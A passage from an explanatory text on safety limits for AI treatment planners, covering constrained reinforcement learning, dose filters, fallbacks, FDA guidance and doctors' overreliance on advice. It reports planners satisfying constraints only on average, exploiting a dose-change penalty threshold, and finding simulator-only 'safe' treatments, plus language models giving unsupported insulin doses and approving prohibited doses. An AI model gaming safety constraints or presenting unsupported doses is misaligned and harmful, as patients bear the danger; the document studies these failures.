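| The chance of a harmful event | Too many bad outcomes overall | Who suffers them, and how badly | Doctors, patients and regulators together |

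A developer should work out how often a planner would reach each limit and how much benefit patients would lose because of it, but should not choose the limits alone. For example, deciding how many severe low-glucose episodes a year are acceptable in return for healthier eyes is a judgement about what matters to patients. The limits should be kept in separate software that the planner's training cannot alter.

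### Why a limit on each dose does not limit exposure

*Admissible Diffusion for Multimodal Interventional Trajectories* (Han, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) uses a tumour simulator in which each dose is limited to 1 unit and about 78% of the drug in the body remains from one step to the next. If a planner gives the maximum dose at every step, the amount in the body rises from 1 to 1.78, 2.39, 2.86 and 3.23 units, and levels off at about 4.5. If anything above 3 units is toxic, the fifth dose takes the patient over that level, even though every dose obeys the single-dose limit.

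When a fraction λ of the drug remains after each step, the accumulation ratio described earlier is 1/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.78, doctors using a dose limit alone would have to cap every dose at 0.66 units to keep exposure below 3, which would rule out a larger first dose that is safe. It is better to limit exposure directly. The largest permissible dose is then 3 minus 78% of the amount present after the previous dose. A patient with no drug in the body can have the full unit, and one who had 2.9 units after the previous dose can have at most 0.74.

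When damage is permanent, λ is effectively 1 and no per-dose limit above zero is enough, because the total keeps growing. The cancer drug doxorubicin damages the heart in this way, so doctors commonly stop at a lifetime total of about 450 to 550 mg per square metre of body surface. At an ordinary dose of 60 mg per square metre every three weeks, the eighth dose takes the total to 480. That dose looks normal on its own, and a planner without the records from a previous hospital may undercount the doses already given.

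A limit on the total dose does not control timing either. Han and colleagues compared three schedules that each gave 4.8 units over 12 steps: one steady, one with more drug at the start, and one with a temporary reduction in the middle. The simulated tumours grew differently under each schedule.

### Working from hazards to limits

A safety engineer decides which limits a planner needs by starting with the ways it could hurt someone. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used expert opinion and published research to define four such hazards for the AI Clinician, covering too little and too much of each of its two treatments. The table gives their definitions. Pressure means average arterial blood pressure in mmHg, and venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

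| Hazard | Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low pressure | Pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid per hour | 54% of 29,089 cases |
| Too much vasopressor | Pressure above 95 | More than 0.65 µg/kg/min | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| Too little fluid | Pressure at most 55, venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 54% of 661 |
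| Too much fluid | Pressure at least 75, venous pressure at least 15, more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated | More than 240 ml per hour | 37% of 9,409 |

The original AI Clinician recommended fewer hazardous decisions than the doctors made for three of the hazards. For lack of fluid, the difference was not statistically significant. The group then retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, a figure they found by trial and error. Out of 984,269 decision points, the doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions, the original AI Clinician recommended 20,079, and the retrained version recommended 18,929.

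That is 12% fewer than the doctors but only 6% fewer than the original planner, and nearly 19,000 hazardous recommendations remained. A hard limit would have blocked them all, but it is less clear that it should have, because the definitions of "hazardous" are crude. Doctors left more than half of the patients with very low pressure untreated, and Festor and colleagues found that these patients tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate (a sign that tissues are short of oxygen). The doctors may have reasonably tolerated low pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well. Some of the patients may also have been dying, and doctors may have deliberately withheld treatment.

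A sudden change in dose can also be hazardous. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) looked for jumps between no vasopressor and the highest dose level, 0.786 µg/kg/min, from one four-hour step to the next. The vasopressor norepinephrine has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so a change in dose takes effect almost at once. A sudden rise can cause very high blood pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm, and a sudden fall can make blood pressure collapse.

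Among 2,160 test patients, 2.6% had such a jump under their doctors' care. A planner trained in the usual way would have given one to 35%. Its state did not include the size of the latest change in dose, and nothing in its training discouraged abrupt changes. Jia and colleagues added the change to the state and penalised changes above 0.75, which cut the share to 7.9%. The planner's estimated value fell from 10.9 to 8.1, compared with 7.2 for the doctors. If those estimates are right, avoiding most of the jumps removed about three quarters of the planner's advantage over the doctors, but off-policy estimates are weak evidence.

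The second-lowest dose level is 0.04, and going from there to the maximum of 0.786 is a change of 0.746, just small enough to avoid the penalty. A planner could therefore go from zero to 0.04 and then to the maximum without penalty. Jia and colleagues found that dose changes became smoother overall, but their headline count includes only jumps between zero and the maximum. A penalty that grew with every change in dose would leave less room for this workaround.

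### Constrained reinforcement learning

With an ordinary penalty, someone has to decide how many points a harm is worth. Constrained reinforcement learning lets them state how much harm is acceptable instead:

maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] subject to E[(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T)/T] ≤ d

Here r is the reward at each of T steps, c is a safety cost that rises as the patient gets into danger, d is the budget, and E is the average over patients and chance. Later rewards and costs may be discounted.

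A common way to solve this is to give the danger score a weight and adjust that weight during training. The planner maximises reward minus the weight times the danger score. After each batch of simulated patients, the training algorithm raises the weight if the average danger score was above d and lowers it if the average was below d. Once the average stays below d, the weight can fall to zero, and the planner is then no longer rewarded for reducing the danger further.

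MedGym, the set of simulators mentioned earlier, includes one for acute low blood pressure. Wang and colleagues gave it a safety cost with four parts:

- one point for every 10 mmHg of arterial pressure above 85, up to two points
- half a point for every mmol per litre of lactate above 2, up to two points
- up to one point for low urine output
- up to one point for low oxygen in the blood

The budget for the average cost is 0.8. A policy that keeps pressure at 93 and everything else normal has a cost of 0.8 at every step, which is within budget. A policy with costs of 0, 0, 4, 0 and 0 over five steps is also within budget, because its average is 0.8. But the cost of 4 could mean a pressure of 105 together with a lactate of 6, in a very sick patient whose drug dose may be far too high.

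The bad steps can come all at once. If nine consecutive hourly decisions each have a cost of 4 and the other 39 in a 48-hour period have none, the average is 0.75. The budget is also an average over patients, so one patient in five could have a cost of 4 at every step while the other four have none, for an average of 0.8.

Something like this happened in MedGym's sepsis simulator, where the cost is the number of breaches of limits on vasopressor dose, lactate and oxygen saturation, and the budget is 0.1 per decision. Wang and colleagues trained a single policy for all patients and tested it on 70 simulated patients not used in training. On average, lactate was below the danger threshold 89% of the time. But the standard deviation between patients was 29 percentage points, close to the maximum of about 31 that is possible with that average. Most patients must therefore have almost never crossed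 the threshold, while roughly one in ten spent nearly the whole time above it.

A constraint also covers only what its cost includes. The low-pressure simulator penalises low pressure in its reward but not in its safety cost. In ten test patients, two policies trained for the whole population produced average pressures of 75 and 78, within the target range of 65 to 80, but pressure was at or above 65 only about 53% of the time.

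Finally, Wang and colleagues count unsafe states toward the constraint only at the moments when the planner makes a decision. In the sepsis simulator, a planner that chooses its own timing can leave up to 36 hours between decisions, and a dangerous lactate level during that gap doesn't count. Afterwards, they do report safety over the whole period, which would reveal such episodes.

### Limits that hold with high probability

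Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, put the limit on the learning algorithm itself:

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The algorithm a takes the data D and returns a policy. The function g measures how much worse that policy is than an acceptable standard, so g is zero or less for an acceptable policy. With δ = 0.05, the algorithm may return an unacceptable policy for at most 5% of the datasets it could have received. If there is too little data to support a change, it keeps the old policy.

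They tested this in the UVA/Padova diabetes simulator. The policy set the insulin dose before each meal, and g measured how much a new policy increased low glucose compared with the starting one. In 200 trials, their algorithm never returned a policy that increased low glucose, and it could find improvements with three to six months of data. A standard algorithm often did return such policies, even though its reward penalised low glucose.

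The need for months of data is statistical. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the tools the group used, limits how far an average can be from the truth. For a score between 0 and 1 averaged over n independent days, the margin is √(ln(1/δ)/2n). With δ = 0.05, it is 0.12 after 100 days and 0.04 after 1,000. An algorithm relying on this bound would reject any new policy whose estimated improvement was smaller than the margin. The margin is wider still when the days come from a different policy and have to be reweighted.

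This guarantee is much stronger than keeping average measured harm within a set limit in a simulator, but it still applies to policies rather than individual doses. If g counts days with low glucose, a policy passes by reducing them from six a month to five, even if one of those five now ends in a seizure. The guarantee is also relative to the starting policy, which may itself have been dangerous.

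A small enough budget for average violations can give a guarantee about a whole course of treatment, because the chance of at least one violation is never larger than the expected number of violations. Over 20 decisions, an expected total of 0.05 violations therefore guarantees at most a 5% chance of any violation. That is an average of one violation per 400 decisions, forty times stricter than MedGym's sepsis budget of 0.1 if each violation counts as one point. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar argument to keep a sepsis planner, with high probability, among patient states and treatments that are common in the records.

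### Checking every dose

A filter checks each dose the planner proposes before the patient receives it. It predicts the dose's effect and reduces or blocks the dose if that effect would break a limit. In the exposure example above, if the planner proposes 1 unit for a patient who already has 2.9 units in the body, the filter reduces the dose to 0.74 units. Unlike a budget, the filter applies the limit to every dose, however safe the earlier ones were.

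Yan and colleagues impose their limits during training because, they say, correcting actions in real time is infeasible in medical treatment. That seems too strong, since insulin pumps already block doses above a programmed maximum, and many suspend insulin when they forecast low glucose. When a doctor gives the drug, the ordering software can check the dose before anyone prepares it.

However, a filter that limits doses also changes the treatment policy. If the planner has learned to give a large dose now and little later, cutting the large dose leaves the patient with too little overall. The developer should train the planner with the filter in place and evaluate the two together. The filter should also use a different model from the planner's, or it will let the same mistakes through.

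### How well limits have worked in tests

Yan and colleagues compared eight ways of training a sepsis planner, using records from 18,923 intensive-care stays. The planners chose fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. Some had explicit limits of at least 92% for oxygen saturation and at least 0.5 ml per kilogram per hour for urine output. Some had a "guardian", a classifier used to discourage combinations of patient state and treatment that are rare in the records. The group then ran all the planners in a simulator that predicts a patient's next state from similar past patients.

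Under the planner with both the limits and the guardian, there were 50% fewer readings of low oxygen and 20% fewer of low urine output than among the doctors' patients. Low readings still occurred because the limits applied only on average.

The four planners that learned directly from the records, without a model of how patients respond, improved oxygen but worsened urine output. One of them cut low-oxygen readings by 59%, more than the planner with both protections. A developer who checked only oxygen would have picked it. Yan and colleagues suggest that oxygen responds quickly to treatment, while urine output depends on slow effects that these planners could not learn. The limits may also conflict, because extra fluid may help the kidneys but can also leak into the lungs.

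Satisfying a limit in a simulator can be weak evidence that a treatment is safe. One planner with explicit limits and no guardian reduced unsafe readings, but it changed the vasopressor dose between steps about 12 times as much as doctors did, and the fluid dose about 76 times as much. It had apparently found strange treatments that looked safe only because the simulator had no similar patients on which to base a prediction. Even the best planner's results come from the kind of simulator it was trained in.

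Han and colleagues tested a limit on exposure in September 2026, using a model that generates the future course of a patient's illness. Whenever the model predicted an exposure above 3, a correction step moved the predicted state towards one with less exposure before the model continued. In 512 simulated patients treated at every step, the correction reduced violations from 89.6% of states to 1.0% when treatment in the simulator tended to persist from one step to the next, but only from 92.8% to 27.7% when it did not. These results come from single runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

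Violations remain partly because the correction takes only three small steps, each of which treats the relation between the model's internal state and exposure as linear. The more basic problem is that the correction changes the forecast but not the doses. If a plan would take a patient to an exposure of 4.5, changing the forecast to 3 only hides the danger. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the unchanged plan may exceed the limit. They also describe an alternative that blocks the dose, which is the right design when the aim is to protect patients.

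Soft limits have drawbacks too, as a November 2026 dose-finding study shows. In the first trials of a cancer drug, doctors treat a few patients at a time and decide after each group whether to raise, keep or lower the dose. They are looking for the highest dose with an acceptable risk of serious side effects. In *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation*, Yuan (2026) trained a planner to make these decisions in simulated trials, with and without a penalty of 0.05 points for each serious side effect. The ranges below cover two training settings for the planner and four conventional designs.

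| | Planner with penalty | Planner without penalty | Conventional designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious side effects per trial | 6.5–7.0 | 9.1–9.8 | 8.2–8.4 |
| Patients treated above a safe dose | 18–19% | 32–36% | 27–29% |
| Trials reaching the correct conclusion | 56–57% | 60–61% | 59–60% |
| Trials stopped early by mistake | 2.1–3.5% | 0.4–0.8% | 0.7–0.8% |

With the penalty, about two or three fewer people per trial had a serious side effect, but the trial was more likely to recommend the wrong dose or abandon a usable drug. A correct conclusion earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so getting the answer right counted as much as avoiding 40 serious side effects, a ratio few doctors would choose if asked directly.

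Yuan describes the penalty as a soft constraint, not a guarantee. The planner has no independent rule against overdosing, while the conventional designs stop using a dose once it looks too toxic. However, the design's use of a fixed statistical rule, rather than the planner, to choose the final dose is worth copying. The rule excludes any dose whose estimated risk is more than 5 percentage points above the target.

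### Checking a whole plan in radiotherapy

Staff can check a whole course of conventional radiotherapy before it starts. This isn't possible for most drug treatment, because later doses depend on how the patient responds. Software calculates how much radiation each small piece of tissue will absorb over the entire course, and staff compare the totals with limits for each organ. For the spinal cord, a common maximum is 45 to 50 gray, the unit of absorbed radiation. For the lungs, doctors often require that no more than 30 to 35% of healthy lung receives 20 gray or more. If a plan exceeds a limit, staff change it before treating the patient.

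This works because the absorbed dose follows from physics and depends little on how the patient feels in the following week. A hard limit also differs from the radiotherapy reward described earlier, which traded the chance of complications against tumour control. With a hard limit on the dose to the spinal cord, a plan cannot exceed that limit and risk paralysing the patient in order to improve tumour control.

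A planner that adjusts treatment along the way can repeat the check for the remaining sessions. Suppose the spinal cord has a limit of 45 gray and has received 1.4 gray in each of 20 sessions, or 28 in total. That leaves 17 gray for the last ten sessions. Raising the dose per session by 30% would add 18.2 gray, so the software can reject that proposal before the next session.

A limit on the total dose to an organ applies only to the treatment schedule it was set for. Larger doses per session do more damage for the same total, and radiation oncologists estimate the effect with n × d × (1 + d/(α/β)), where n is the number of sessions, d is the dose per session, and α/β describes how sensitive a tissue is to the size of each dose. With a typical α/β of 2 gray for the spinal cord, 50 gray scores 100 when given in 25 sessions and 300 when given in five. A planner that can change the dose per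 session needs a limit on this score, because a limit on the total dose alone would allow a schedule that could paralyze the patient.

The calculation also assumes that the patient's anatomy stays the same. Patients lose weight, tumours shrink and organs move, so a plan that passed on the first day can exceed a limit by the fourth week unless staff repeat the scans.

### When the state estimate is wrong

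A limit is applied to the software's estimate of a patient's condition, so a measurement error can prevent it from working. A blood-pressure sensor mounted 10 cm too low reads about 7.5 mmHg too high. If a patient's true pressure is 50 mmHg, the sensor reads about 57.5, and Festor's rule against leaving a pressure below 55 untreated is not triggered.

A developer can add a safety margin to allow for random errors. If a glucose sensor's error has a standard deviation of 10 mg per decilitre, the reading must be about 86 for the system to be roughly 95% confident that the true value is above 70. A margin does much less against a constant error, such as the falsely high sensor readings caused by a cancer drug. To guard against that kind of error, the system needs a second measurement from a different source.

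Estimates of exposure are particularly error-prone because they usually depend on an assumed clearance rate. Suppose the filter assumes that 78% of the drug remains after each step, but in a patient with failing kidneys 90% remains. The filter would estimate that a steady dose of 0.66 units per step keeps exposure at the limit of 3, while the true level climbs towards 6.6. Han and colleagues found that a wrong clearance rate did little harm to their model's predictions, probably because the model could infer exposure from past doses. A hard limit lacks this tolerance because it uses the exposure estimate as given.

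### Patients the limit does not suit

Some patients need a value that would be dangerous for others. After a brain haemorrhage, doctors sometimes use vasopressors to raise blood pressure well above normal so that enough blood gets through narrowed arteries. Festor's rule on excessive vasopressor would label this as hazardous. Doctors need a way to change the limit for a specific patient, with a recorded reason and an expiry time so that the exception does not continue after the patient recovers.

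Limits can also contradict each other. The rules for Festor's four hazards never do, because those that call for treatment apply at a blood pressure of 55 or less and those against excess apply at 75 or more. But the group lists further hazards that a finished system should cover, including large volumes of fluid for people with severe lung injury. With that rule added, a patient with low blood pressure, low venous pressure and injured lungs may need fluid but be forbidden a large amount of it. A small dose of fluid with a vasopressor might satisfy both rules. If nothing does, the software should follow an order of priority that doctors set beforehand, or hand the decision to a doctor, rather than compare penalty points that nobody chose with such a patient in mind.

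Every limit on overdosing also blocks some doses that would have helped. Suppose a filter blocks 50 of every 1,000 doses, of which 10 would have caused harm and 40 were correct. The filter is worthwhile only if a harmful dose does more than four times as much damage as withholding a correct one. That may well be true for insulin when withholding a correct dose means an hour of slightly high glucose, but it may not be for a vasopressor in a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing. Developers should report how many correct doses a filter blocks, and should set lower limits as well as upper ones, as Festor and colleagues did. If recovery requires a minimum exposure, as in Myers's model, an upper limit below that minimum makes recovery impossible.

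### A safe next action must also exist

A filter can only choose among the actions its rules allow, and the rules can conflict so that none are left. Suppose one rule forbids changing a vasopressor dose by more than 0.2 µg/kg/min at a time, and another forbids doses above 0.45 when pressure exceeds 95. A patient on 0.8 improves suddenly, and the pressure rises to 100. The first rule now requires a dose between 0.6 and 1.0 and the second requires 0.45 or less, so no dose satisfies both, even though each rule is sensible and every earlier dose may have obeyed them.

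A developer can prevent this by working backwards to a maximum dose. If the dose never exceeds 0.65, a single step down always reaches 0.45, but patients in deep shock may then get too little. It is probably better here to let the dose fall faster than it can rise, since a quick reduction is less dangerous when pressure is already high.

More generally, a system needs a set of safe states from which at least one permitted action will always keep the patient in the set. Control engineers call this a controlled invariant set. A filter should reject any dose that would take the patient out of the set, even if it would cause no immediate harm.

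Insulin cannot be taken back out of the body once it has been given. Suppose each unit lowers a patient's glucose by 25 mg per decilitre, the current reading is 140, four units are still active and no meal is coming. Glucose is on course to fall to 40, and the pump cannot prevent this even by giving no more insulin. A filter that only checked whether glucose was above 100 would have allowed all four units.

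Before each dose, the system should check whether the patient would stay safe if the pump gave nothing afterwards. If a patient has a glucose of 140 mg/dL and one unit of insulin still active, another unit would bring them to a safe 90, but two would bring them to 65, which is too low. For insulin, a short pause is usually a reasonable fallback, although a long one lets acids build up in the blood. For a vasopressor, stopping suddenly may be the most dangerous thing the system could do, so its designers have to choose a different fallback.

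The test must also allow for the strongest plausible response, not just the average one. If a unit might lower this patient's glucose by 40 instead of 25, one more unit could take them to 60, so the filter should allow no more than 0.75 units.

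## Who or what would catch a dangerous dose?

A dose limit can fail to catch a false sensor reading, and the reading can even make the limit favour a dangerous dose. Suppose a patient recovering from sepsis has an average arterial pressure of 75 mmHg without any vasopressor. A fluid-filled tube connects an artery to a pressure sensor, which a nurse has clamped to a pole at the level of the patient's heart. The nurse lowers the bed by 30 cm and forgets to move the sensor. The sensor, now 30 cm above the heart, reads about 22 mmHg too low, so the monitor shows 53 mmHg.

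A planner that decides every four hours recommends norepinephrine at 0.3 µg/kg/min. The hazard rule described earlier, against leaving a pressure below 55 untreated, supports this advice. If staff give that dose, the true pressure might rise to 110 while the monitor shows a reassuring 88.

| Safeguard | Effect in this case | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | Accepts the reading | 53 is a possible pressure, and the signal has a normal shape |
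| Detection of unfamiliar patients | Finds nothing unusual | The training records contain many patients with sepsis and a pressure of 53 |
| Refusal to advise | Does not happen | The planner's estimates for such patients rest on plenty of data |
| Alarm | Warns of low pressure, then stays silent when the true pressure is too high | It uses the same sensor |
| Fallback mode | Never starts | No other safeguard has detected a fault |
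| Clinician review | May approve the dose | The dose suits the number on the monitor |

All six safeguards can fail because they rely on the same false number. An inflatable cuff on the patient's arm would show 75 and expose the error. A nurse might also catch it by noticing that the patient is alert, has warm hands and is passing plenty of urine.

A developer who assumes that safeguards fail independently can badly overestimate how many dangerous doses they will catch. If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous doses independently, only 1 in 1,000 gets past all three. But if 5% of dangerous doses come from a fault that defeats all three at once, at least 1 in 20 gets through.

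### Faults in sensors and pumps

Software can catch cruder faults more easily. A glucose reading of zero is impossible in a living patient, and ten identical readings in a row suggest a stuck sensor. A sudden change is harder to interpret, because blood pressure can collapse within a minute. A constant error, like that of the misplaced pressure sensor, produces no suspicious pattern.

The software can look for a pump fault by comparing the patient's response with its forecast. Suppose a pump reports delivering 3 units of insulin, which should lower glucose by 120 mg/dL, but a leak lets only 15% reach the patient. Glucose then falls by only 18 mg/dL. The software can detect the mismatch, but an unrecorded meal or an infection could also explain it. Claude chose the wrong explanation in the leaking-pump test described earlier. When a response is much weaker than expected, someone should check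 the equipment before the system gives more drug.

This comparison would not expose the misplaced pressure sensor. The sensor's error is the same before and after the dose, so the displayed pressure rises by the right amount.

### Patients unlike those in the data

A planner can also receive correct readings from a patient it has no good basis for treating. One way to detect this is to measure how closely the patient resembles people in the training records. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) describes a sepsis planner that finds the 100 cases most similar to the patient's, calculates the death rate after each of twelve treatments, and recommends the treatment with the lowest rate.

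Splitting the 100 cases evenly would leave about eight per treatment, so one death would change a rate by 12 percentage points. Such a planner could exclude treatments that few of the similar patients had received. It would also need a limit on how different those patients may be, because the search returns 100 cases even when none is a good match.

Using past records of 6,928 patients, Sivaraman and colleagues estimated that their planner's policy was better overall than the doctors'. Its advantage was significantly smaller, and may have become a disadvantage, for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems and for patients whose plausible treatments differed widely. A high organ-failure score made almost no difference to the advantage, so refusing to advise on the sickest patients would not have prevented the problem. These are off-policy estimates, with the weaknesses described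 earlier.

The simulator in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies patients' insulin sensitivity, absorption and clearance, but the planner doesn't receive these values. A real patient who is unusual only in such traits will resemble the training patients until the first doses take effect. Starting with small doses and comparing the response with the forecast may reveal the difference before the patient comes to much harm.

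Refusing to advise has a cost too, since doctors get no help with exactly the cases they find hardest.

### What FDA asks of closed-loop devices

FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives detailed advice on these safeguards. It covers devices that automatically adjust treatment in response to measurements from the patient's body, such as insulin systems and pumps that control blood pressure. Its recommendations are not legally binding and do not cover a planner that only advises a doctor. FDA did not intend them to address machine learning specifically, but it does ask makers of learned controllers to describe the model, its training and how well the data represent the intended patients, and to discuss their test plans with the agency.

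FDA wants evidence that a sensor's reading follows the value the device must control. A sensor accurate enough for a doctor to consult may not be accurate enough to control a pump. For example, a device for newborns may need to control oxygen in arterial blood but can only measure it through the skin, and such sensors can lose accuracy when oxygen is low. Developers should also account for delays, drift, missing data and interference from other treatments.

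The controller has to work for different patients and as each patient changes over time. Developers should specify how quickly it responds and how far it may overshoot. FDA warns that a dosing rule may behave differently when a machine applies it more often than people did in the original study. With a slow-acting drug, for instance, a controller that checks every five minutes instead of every hour could give more doses before the earlier ones have taken full effect. Two controllers can also interfere with each other. Anaesthetics can lower blood pressure, so a device that deepens anaesthesia may cause another to give more vasopressor.

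Automatic treatment should begin only when the device has enough information about the patient. If the device detects a fault, it should switch to a fallback mode, display the reason, and let staff take over unobstructed. Staff will need to see recent doses and vital signs. Designers also have to allow for the time a person takes to notice the problem, reach the device and respond.

According to FDA, automation may lead users to trust the device without checking, watch it less closely, lose track of the patient's condition, or forget how to do the task themselves. The device can also hide a patient's decline. If a patient is bleeding internally, the device may keep blood pressure at 70 by steadily raising the vasopressor dose, so the pressure alarm never sounds. FDA therefore recommends that the device show how much drug it has given and warn users when it stays at its maximum rate for longer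 than expected.

Before a device reaches patients, developers may need to combine bench tests, computer simulations and animal studies. FDA recommends testing under the worst conditions a device could plausibly meet, including noisy or missing signals, a failed pump and changes in other drugs. To test the pressure sensor above, for example, a tester should lower the bed. In hardware-in-the-loop tests, engineers connect the real equipment to a simulated patient. Animal studies should answer questions that other tests cannot, and the developer has to explain why the animal's response is relevant to people. If a fallback mode depends on a nurse taking over, the developer should also test whether nurses can do so in time.

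### Why stopping a drug can be dangerous

A drug pump can respond to a fault without turning off. FDA gives the example of a pump that loses its sensor, alerts the user and continues at a predetermined rate.

When a blood pressure sensor fails, stopping norepinephrine may be more dangerous than continuing it, because the drug wears off within minutes. If a patient's pressure is 70 with the drug and 40 without it, stopping could leave the brain and heart with too little blood before anyone arrives. Holding the latest dose avoids this, but it also continues any overdose that the faulty sensor caused. It is usually better to return to the last dose given before the readings became suspect, call a nurse at once and measure the pressure with a cuff. That dose should be used only for a short time, because it becomes unsafe if the patient's condition changes.

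Insulin acts much more slowly. It can still cause low glucose after the pump stops, so the person may also need sugar. Stopping the pump for too long causes high glucose. Pumps generally contain only rapid-acting insulin, so a person with type 1 diabetes has no long-acting supply to fall back on, and acids can build up in the blood to a life-threatening level after several hours.

A reasonable fallback for an insulin pump is to deliver the background rate that the patient's doctor programmed, make no automatic corrections, and prompt the patient to do a finger-prick test. If the last reliable forecast was for low blood sugar, the pump should pause insulin delivery before switching to that rate.

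Restarting automatic control is also risky. If a parent injects three units of insulin while the system is off, and the system restarts with no record of them, it may give that dose again. FDA recommends that the device prompt the user to enter any treatment they gave while it was off.

### How doctors respond to suggested doses

When a planner only gives advice, a doctor is the last safeguard. Doctors may accept bad advice because they trust the software too much, which researchers call overreliance. They may also ignore good advice, in which case even an excellent planner doesn't help the patient.

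Researchers at Imperial College London, including some of the AI Clinician's creators, have studied both errors. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to each prescribe fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients on a computer. Cases came with no advice, with doses chosen by other doctors, with the AI Clinician's doses, or with those doses and a simple explanation of which patient data had most influenced the AI Clinician's choice.

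AI advice shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml per hour, or 85 ml per hour with an explanation, compared with prescriptions for the same patients without advice. It shifted vasopressor doses by 0.05 µg/kg/min with or without an explanation. The explanation therefore had no measurable extra influence, and doctors' opinions of how useful the explanations were did not predict whether they followed the advice. The study can't show whether the changes were improvements, because nobody knows the best dose for these patients. A better explanation might have had more effect, since some doctors thought the listed factors made little physiological sense.

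*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors would stop a dangerous dose in a mock intensive-care room with a mannequin, a working monitor and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each of 38 doctors saw six simulated patients, for 228 trials in total. The researchers wrote all the supposed AI suggestions themselves and made a third of them unsafe, with far too much or too little fluid or vasopressor.

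The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe suggestions if a machine were about to carry them out. The paper's headline figure of 92% also includes doctors who would have asked for senior help instead. The doctors said they would also stop 29% of the safe suggestions, though some of those objections may have been reasonable because a safe suggestion was not necessarily the best one.

At these rates, if 10 of every 1,000 suggestions on a real ward were unsafe, doctors would stop about 8 of them, along with 287 of the 990 safe ones. About 97% of the suggestions they stopped would be safe, which might lead them to object less often.

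Unsafe advice could influence even doctors who recognised a problem. After seeing it, they changed their own vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Requests for a second opinion rose from 40% before any advice to 57% after unsafe advice. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse then argued for keeping the AI's dose, and two of the 38 doctors, both junior, accepted an unsafe dose they had first rejected.

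Doctors may well catch dangerous advice less often in practice. The unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors had no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had tested the AI prospectively. They also had correct patient data. In the bed example, the recommended dose would look sensible to anyone who believed the monitor's reading.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where 19 of the doctors looked. Their eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones. Nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation rather than the four explanations beside it, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest increase in attention to the explanations. The main simulation report, by Festor's group, adds that doctors did not look more at the patient's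 chart or monitor after unsafe advice, so there was no sign that they went back to check the underlying data.

Sivaraman's group ran an experiment with 228 American critical-care doctors to test whether the form of advice matters. Each doctor chose treatments for four to six difficult sepsis cases, one of them without advice. Five experts had rated the possible treatments beforehand.

| Advice shown | Doctors chose a top-rated treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
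|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw one recommendation did much better than the recommendations. They also did better than doctors without advice, but that difference was not statistically significant. Many seem to have used a poor recommendation as a starting point, for example by keeping its fluid plan and changing the vasopressor.

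Doctors still showed signs of overreliance. They chose the exact treatment the AI recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% when unaided, and this increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. Warnings could also mislead them. When the list of treatments to avoid was poor, doctors chose those on it only 4.1% of the time, down from 15.5%, even though some were good.

The experiment used written cases and relied on expert ratings instead of patients' outcomes. Most of the doctors worked at academic hospitals. The results support showing one clear recommendation rather than a list of warnings, but they do not establish that the advice would help patients.

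Alerts have not always protected patients in practice. Imperial College London's *Impact and Safety of AI in Decision Making in the ICU*, the registration for the mannequin study, cites earlier research in which staff frequently ignored AI alerts. Festor's team points to a kidney-injury alert that performed well on past records but worsened outcomes when hospitals used it.

### When a language model proposes the dose

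*Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, an Oxford thesis (Luo, 2025), gives reason to doubt that a language model's errors are easier to catch when it explains its recommendation in fluent medical prose. Luo asked models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families to set insulin rates for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes.

In one case, a nine-year-old had a glucose of 164 mg/dL. A small Qwen model used the assumption that 0.5 units of insulin would lower glucose by 100 mg/dL, so reaching its chosen target of 80 should have taken about 0.4 units. But it mixed up units per 100 mg/dL with mg/dL per unit, made two more arithmetic errors and arrived at 32.8 units, nearly two days' insulin for this child. Spread over 15 minutes, that dose came to 131 units per hour. The permitted maximum was 9, so the model output 5 instead, with no calculation to support it.

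By luck, 5 units per hour for 15 minutes was less than the correction the child needed. A doctor who saw only the final answer would have had little reason to object. A dose limit would not have caught the failure either, because the dose was within the limit.

Asking the Qwen models to reason step by step often made them give insulin more aggressively. In some groups, glucose was in range for longer, but severe low glucose also became more common. The largest models did better. All of these models are now old, so Luo's error rates are a poor guide to current systems.

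Tests of newer models in 2026 still found dangerous errors:

- Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, asked eight models 230 consumer questions about acetaminophen and ibuprofen. The models wrongly approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the doses that the labels prohibited. The newest, GPT-5.6-terra, approved 14.9%. Some of these doses broke a cautious product label without exceeding the general daily maximum, so they were not all equally dangerous.
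- *RealICU* (2026) tested a GPT-5.4 agent on intensive-care records. It found more of the useful actions than a simpler system, but its score for harmful suggestions doubled, from 0.234 to 0.473. The largest group of harmful suggestions concerned blood pressure and vasopressors.
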